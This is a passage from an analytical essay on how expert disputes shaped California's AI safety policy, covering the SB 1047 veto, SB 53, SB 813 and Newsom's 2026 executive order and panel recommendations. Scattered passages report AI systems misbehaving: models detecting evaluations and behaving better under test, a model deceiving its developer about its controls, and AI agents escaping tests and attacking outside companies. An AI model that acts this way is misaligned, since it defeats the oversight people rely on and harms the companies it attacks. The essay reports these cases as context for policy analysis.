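The evidence also fits the third possibility. Newsom had doubts before most of the arguments reached him, he used only some of them, and he announced Li's new role alongside the veto. The point about small models looks like a reason someone found late, since hardly anyone had been urging it on him. Even on this account, the dispute had some effect. If Li, Ng and LeCun had all supported the bill, Newsom would have had to reject the advice of six famous scientists, and he could not have presented Li, one of the most famous, as a leader of the alternative.

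It is hard to tell from outside whether an argument changed a governor's decision or only helped him justify it, because a governor who is persuaded by an argument will usually repeat it in public too. Dated drafts of the veto message would help, as would the date Newsom's office first asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar to lead the new work. If his staff approached them in early September, he had probably mostly decided before he watched the debate backstage.

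### What experiments find about expert disagreement

Political scientists and psychologists have tested whether seeing experts disagree makes people less willing to support a policy. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported a U.S. survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced people's support for environmental policy.

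Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of scientific agreement in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) by telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points. Their support for action also rose, but much less, and mainly through changes in their beliefs about the climate.

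The study closest to the coverage of SB 1047 is Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. Some also read comments from one expert on each side, which made them worse at telling apart the questions on which experts largely agreed and those on which they were divided, even though they had seen the numbers. Readers who saw Hinton quoted against LeCun in 2024 had no such numbers, because nobody had polled researchers on the bill.

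Newsom's position was very different from that of these participants, who read a short text about a decision they would never have to make. He had months, a staff, and direct access to people on both sides, and he faced lobbyists and party colleagues who wanted something from him. An average effect across a large sample is also a poor guide to how one unusual person will react.

Studies of politicians are more relevant, and they suggest that politicians' existing beliefs strongly affect how they interpret evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information about public and private services. The politicians often misread it when it conflicted with their existing views, and giving them more information made them rely on those views more. If Newsom reacted similarly, months of argument between scientists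 would mostly have strengthened the doubts he expressed in May. But the comparison is loose, because the Danish politicians were interpreting figures about services, not choosing between rival experts.

Disagreement among experts could also influence a governor indirectly, by reducing voters' support for a bill. That probably mattered little for SB 1047, since most Californians still supported it after months of publicity about the scientists' dispute.

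## What Newsom decided in 2025 and 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study some of the powers he had rejected in 2024. The evidence, the experts' advice and the proposals had all changed between these decisions. Newsom's temperament and party can't explain why the decisions differed, since he made all three.

### Li's working group

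Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led the group that Newsom announced on the day of the veto. It included 20 other scholars, mostly from the leaders' institutions. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and invited comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, came out on 17 June.

The advisers Newsom chose after vetoing SB 1047 drew on existing research and on lessons from the early internet, the tobacco industry and energy companies' handling of climate research. They took much of their account of AI's capabilities and dangers directly from the international review led by Bengio, who had supported the bill.

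Bommasani and colleagues set out eight principles without arguing for or against any particular bill. The principles supported published safety information, outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that these mostly matched what Newsom had just vetoed. The big exception was legal liability, which the group hardly discussed.

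They also rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This undercut the distinction Newsom had drawn in 2024 between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. The comparison shows that a prediction can count as evidence, but it doesn't show that predictions about AI are reliable. Physicists understand explosions much better than anyone understands AI, and the group itself wrote that AI evaluation was not yet a rigorous science.

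The group was more accepting of thresholds than Li had been in her article against SB 1047. It called them "often imperfect but necessary tools" and compared four kinds, based on the developer or on the model's cost, abilities or effect on the public. Like critics of SB 1047's early drafts, it noted that a company can measure a model's abilities only after training it.

Thresholds based on computing have a different weakness, which is that they go out of date as developers need less computing to build equally capable models. The group illustrated this with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that showed how cheaply developers could now reach a given level of performance. If the computing needed for a certain ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. It would then fall well under SB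 1047's threshold but be no less dangerous. The group therefore wanted the state to be able to revise or replace its thresholds.

Bengio and Lessig reviewed the draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, a critic of numerical estimates of AI risk. People from both sides of the 2024 argument therefore had a chance to correct the text, though reviewing it did not mean endorsing it. Newsom welcomed the final version and thanked the experts for helping California develop AI with safety "at the top of mind" (Governor of California, 2025).

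### What the group said about danger

Bommasani and colleagues devoted a section to what had changed since the veto. They wrote that, even in the three months since their draft, evidence had grown that AI could help novices make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and that people could lose control of AI.

Most of this evidence came from the companies. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with known biological threats. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for assisting serious cyberattacks. The group also cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test about practical laboratory problems.

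The experiments Newsom could have read in 2024 tested planning but not laboratory work. The virology result is relevant to that gap, but it came from a written test. A novice who gets a correct answer about why a culture died may not have the equipment or skill to grow another.

Some findings also cast doubt on the tests themselves. Models could often detect that they were being evaluated, so they might behave better in tests than in real use, and the tests would then understate the danger.

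The group reported that experts still disagreed about when large-scale harm might occur. Some thought it was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. The group recommended rules that would generate more evidence.

### The letter for SB 813

While the group was revising its draft, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig wrote to California's lawmakers again, this time with 17 others and about a different bill. The non-profit Fathom (2025) published the letter, which is dated 17 April.

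According to the letter, SB 813 would have the state attorney general accredit independent organisations of experts, which would write AI safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would receive "certain legal protections under state law".

During the debate over SB 1047 in August 2024, the four had argued that voluntary promises were not enough, but they now supported a system they called "entirely voluntary".

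The legal protections make the two positions compatible. A company that feared, as Ng did, that a jury would judge its safeguards with hindsight could reduce that risk by meeting a published standard. But a reckless company could stay out. The protections might also reduce people's chance of compensation if a model that met the standard harmed them.

The letter shows that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not attached to the design of SB 1047. They may still have wanted compulsory rules, since the signatories acknowledged that they might disagree about what else the law should do. Newsom eventually signed SB 813, a framework for organisations that check AI systems for safety, in 2026.

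### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener based SB 53 largely on the working group's recommendations. Its central duty, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing the dangers of frontier models. SB 1047 would also have required a published safety plan, but it added much more:

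| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Every developer of a covered model | Only developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
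| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

SB 53's penalties were also lighter, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost the developer of a $100 million model up to $10 million. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. A company can be fined for breaking its own published plan, but that plan may be weak.

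SB 53 was more specific than SB 1047 in a few places. It defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while SB 1047 had not put a number on "mass casualties". According to the California Legislature's summary, it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Senator Scott Wiener's office said it was also the first law to require a developer to tell the state if a model deceives the developer about how well its controls are working and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

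The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. It originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement late in the summer of 2025. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The working group had described its approach as "trust but verify", and Transformer observed that the bill was now more trust than verification. The state would depend on incident reports and on employees willing to speak up.

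When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that excludes even more developers, but he signed it. Those two objections therefore can't have been enough on their own to make him reject a bill, although he may have minded them less because SB 53 imposed lighter duties.

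### Where the six scientists stood

Russell publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 53 and repeated the August letter's comparison with sandwich shops, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Li had opposed SB 1047, but her working group supplied the principles for SB 53. When Newsom signed SB 53, she, Cuéllar and Chayes said in a joint statement that the law moved California towards the approach in their report. The statement was supportive but not a campaign for the bill. It was also consistent with Li's position in 2024, when she said she wanted legislation but objected to liability for other people's misuse and to a shutdown rule, neither of which is in SB 53.

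Hinton and Bengio had supported a stricter bill in 2024 and a voluntary scheme in April 2025. SB 53 falls somewhere between the two, so they had little reason to object to its requirements, though they might have regretted what it left out.

Ng still opposed laws of this kind. In July 2025 he wrote in his newsletter that he was disappointed that Congress had dropped a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That ban was still under consideration when Li's group finished its work, as Government Technology reported, and it could have blocked SB 53.

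LeCun did not soften his position either. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to run a cyberattack with little human involvement, a US senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun replied on X that people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence were scaring everyone with dubious studies.

The dispute among the six had therefore narrowed but not ended. Li and Russell could both accept a law about transparency, while Ng and LeCun still objected to regulating the development of AI. Li's shift mattered more to Newsom than one by Ng or LeCun would have, because he had asked for her advice.

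The companies also resisted SB 53 less fiercely than SB 1047. Transformer reported that they mostly complained privately, in Wiener's office, and that their complaints were now about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

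### The order of September 2026

Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as a "change of tune" that revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

Newsom's executive order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They were to work out how to require outside evaluation of AI models, independent checks on the safety plans that companies publish under SB 53, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Ruskin (2026), in *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*, pointed out that the order did not itself require companies to have a kill switch. An executive order can direct state agencies, but imposing that requirement on private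 companies, as SB 1047 would have done, would normally take a new law.

Newsom also wanted companies to report more incidents, including the kind of hacking that had prompted the order. SB 53 defined reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 had. It covered loss of control over a model if that caused death or injury, so a company might not have had to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

The governor's language had become more urgent. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The stakes are too high to wait or delay action." Yet he presented the order as an addition to California's existing safety laws, not as a correction of the veto. He had some grounds for this, since he had also said in the veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he was now asking experts how to write a shutdown duty, which the bill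 he vetoed in 2024 had already included.

Much of the pressure on Newsom now came from inside the industry. Earlier that month an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down. Ruskin reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

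### The panel and its recommendations

On 23 September Newsom named four experts to advise the agencies, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who had been the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on legal systems for AI;
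- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who had led the White House science office under President Biden;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of technology and had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

None of the six famous scientists was on the panel. Newsom's office introduced the panel's members by their research and government posts rather than their views on SB 1047. Hadfield has the clearest connection to the earlier debate, because she had signed the SB 813 letter with Hinton, Bengio and Russell and had reviewed the draft by Li's group.

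Newsom's choice of people suggests that his question had changed. In 2024 he wanted a scientific analysis of where AI was heading, and two of the three people he chose to lead it ran university centres for AI and computing. In 2026 he mostly chose people who study government or have worked in it. Nelson said the order posed the right questions, "not whether to govern AI, but how". Much of the disagreement among the six scientists had been about whether to govern it.

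The state published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state set safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and use, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

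Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that they can shut down their large systems, report critical incidents within 48 hours, and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies rather than let companies choose their own. A staff member at METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them.

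These proposals are stricter than SB 1047 in several ways. SB 1047 relied more on companies' own judgement and would have required the attorney general to go to court to stop a violation. The new reporting deadline is a day shorter than SB 1047's. The proposals would also allow limits on automated AI research, which SB 1047 did not, and such limits contradict LeCun's view that the law should leave research alone.

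Even so, the advisers wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," a line quoted in AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page for an immediate cap. Under their proposal, the state would impose one only when automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. Deciding when that point has come would require a forecast, so legislators could end up repeating the 2024 argument about how much evidence is enough.

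The proposed shutdown power also raises Li's question again about copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. A new law would have to exclude those copies, as SB 1047's final text did, or specify how anyone could shut them down.

Anthropic welcomed the proposals for independent evaluation in a comment from Cuéllar, who had led the 2025 working group with Li and was now the company's chief global affairs officer. His move is another example of how few people in this debate stayed entirely outside the industry, though it does not show that his earlier advice favoured Anthropic.

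The recommendations had not become law by early December 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Newsom leaves office in January and that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting then.

### Comparing the three decisions

| Decision | Evidence available | Experts' alignment | Content of the measure | Industry's position | Outcome |
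|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SB 1047 | Small, inconclusive experiments and company ratings | The six split three against three | Precautions, audits, shutdown ability and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Mostly opposed, with qualified support from Anthropic | Vetoed |
| 2025, SB 53 | Company tests close to danger levels, but no catastrophe | Li's group and Russell both favoured transparency, while Ng and LeCun still opposed regulating development | Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Quieter opposition, with Anthropic in favour | Signed |
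| 2026, executive order | AI agents had attacked real companies | A panel without the six, and alarm among AI companies' own staff and executives | A study of shutdown powers, outside evaluation and wider reporting | Some leaders wanted a slowdown, while many founders and investors wanted no new rules | Order signed and recommendations published, but no law yet |

Between 2024 and 2025, four things changed in ways that would make a signature more likely: the evidence of danger was stronger, the experts Newsom trusted had reached some agreement, the bill required less, and the companies objected less. Any one of these changes might explain why he signed, and two decisions are too few to separate their effects.

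The changes also affected each other. Wiener wrote a milder bill partly because Li's group had recommended transparency and said little about liability, and companies opposed the milder bill less strongly. If Newsom signed the bill because it was milder, the experts were still partly responsible, because they had helped shape its content. A comparison of two equally strict bills would not show that influence.

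Newsom had also helped create the agreement. He chose the leaders of the working group, asked them for guardrails, and then received a bill based on their work. He would have found it awkward to reject that bill, whatever he thought of its merits. That awkwardness is a different kind of influence from independent scientists reaching the same conclusion and persuading a sceptical governor.

Independent checks on the companies offer a slightly cleaner comparison, because expert advice about them changed much less than the circumstances. Li's group supported outside evaluation in June 2025, but legislators removed the audits from SB 53 and Newsom signed it without them. In September 2026 he asked how to make independent checks compulsory. The main new developments by then were the attacks by AI agents and the public alarm that followed. This suggests that expert support was not enough to secure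 the audits and that these events brought them back into consideration.

This is still weak evidence about Newsom. The legislature removed the audits before the bill reached him, so nobody knows whether he would have vetoed SB 53 if they had stayed in. Ordering a study is also much easier than signing a law that companies must obey, particularly for a governor who is about to leave office.

The shutdown duty has a similar history. It was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53 or the eight principles of Li's group, and Newsom took it up again after the attacks. Li, Ng and LeCun had still not reached an agreement with Hinton, Bengio and Russell, so he evidently did not need the six to agree before he reopened the subject. Their agreement may have mattered more in 2024, when he had no incidents to point to and had to rely more on other people's judgement.

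Politics had also changed. By 2026 President Trump had rescinded the federal executive order on AI that was in force in 2024, and he opposed strict regulation, which strengthened the case for a state law. Newsom is also widely expected to run for president in 2028, and confronting Trump over AI could help him with Democratic voters. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described an electorate that wanted AI regulation. It reported that a political fund opposed to regulation, which had started with more than $100 million, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

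The fund's original backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway, a Newsom donor. It began its campaign in August 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 the next month. His signing counts somewhat against the theory that wealthy friends control his AI policy, although SB 53 was mild enough that they may not have cared much. A year later, many in the industry still wanted little regulation. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

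If the legislature had sent Newsom SB 1047 again, word for word, after the attacks of 2026, his decision would have been a better test of what influenced him. Signing it would have shown that something other than the bill's content had changed his mind, but not whether it was the evidence, the experts or the politics. He will probably never face that choice. Any bill based on the November recommendations is likely to go to Becerra, and his decision will be little help in explaining Newsom's.
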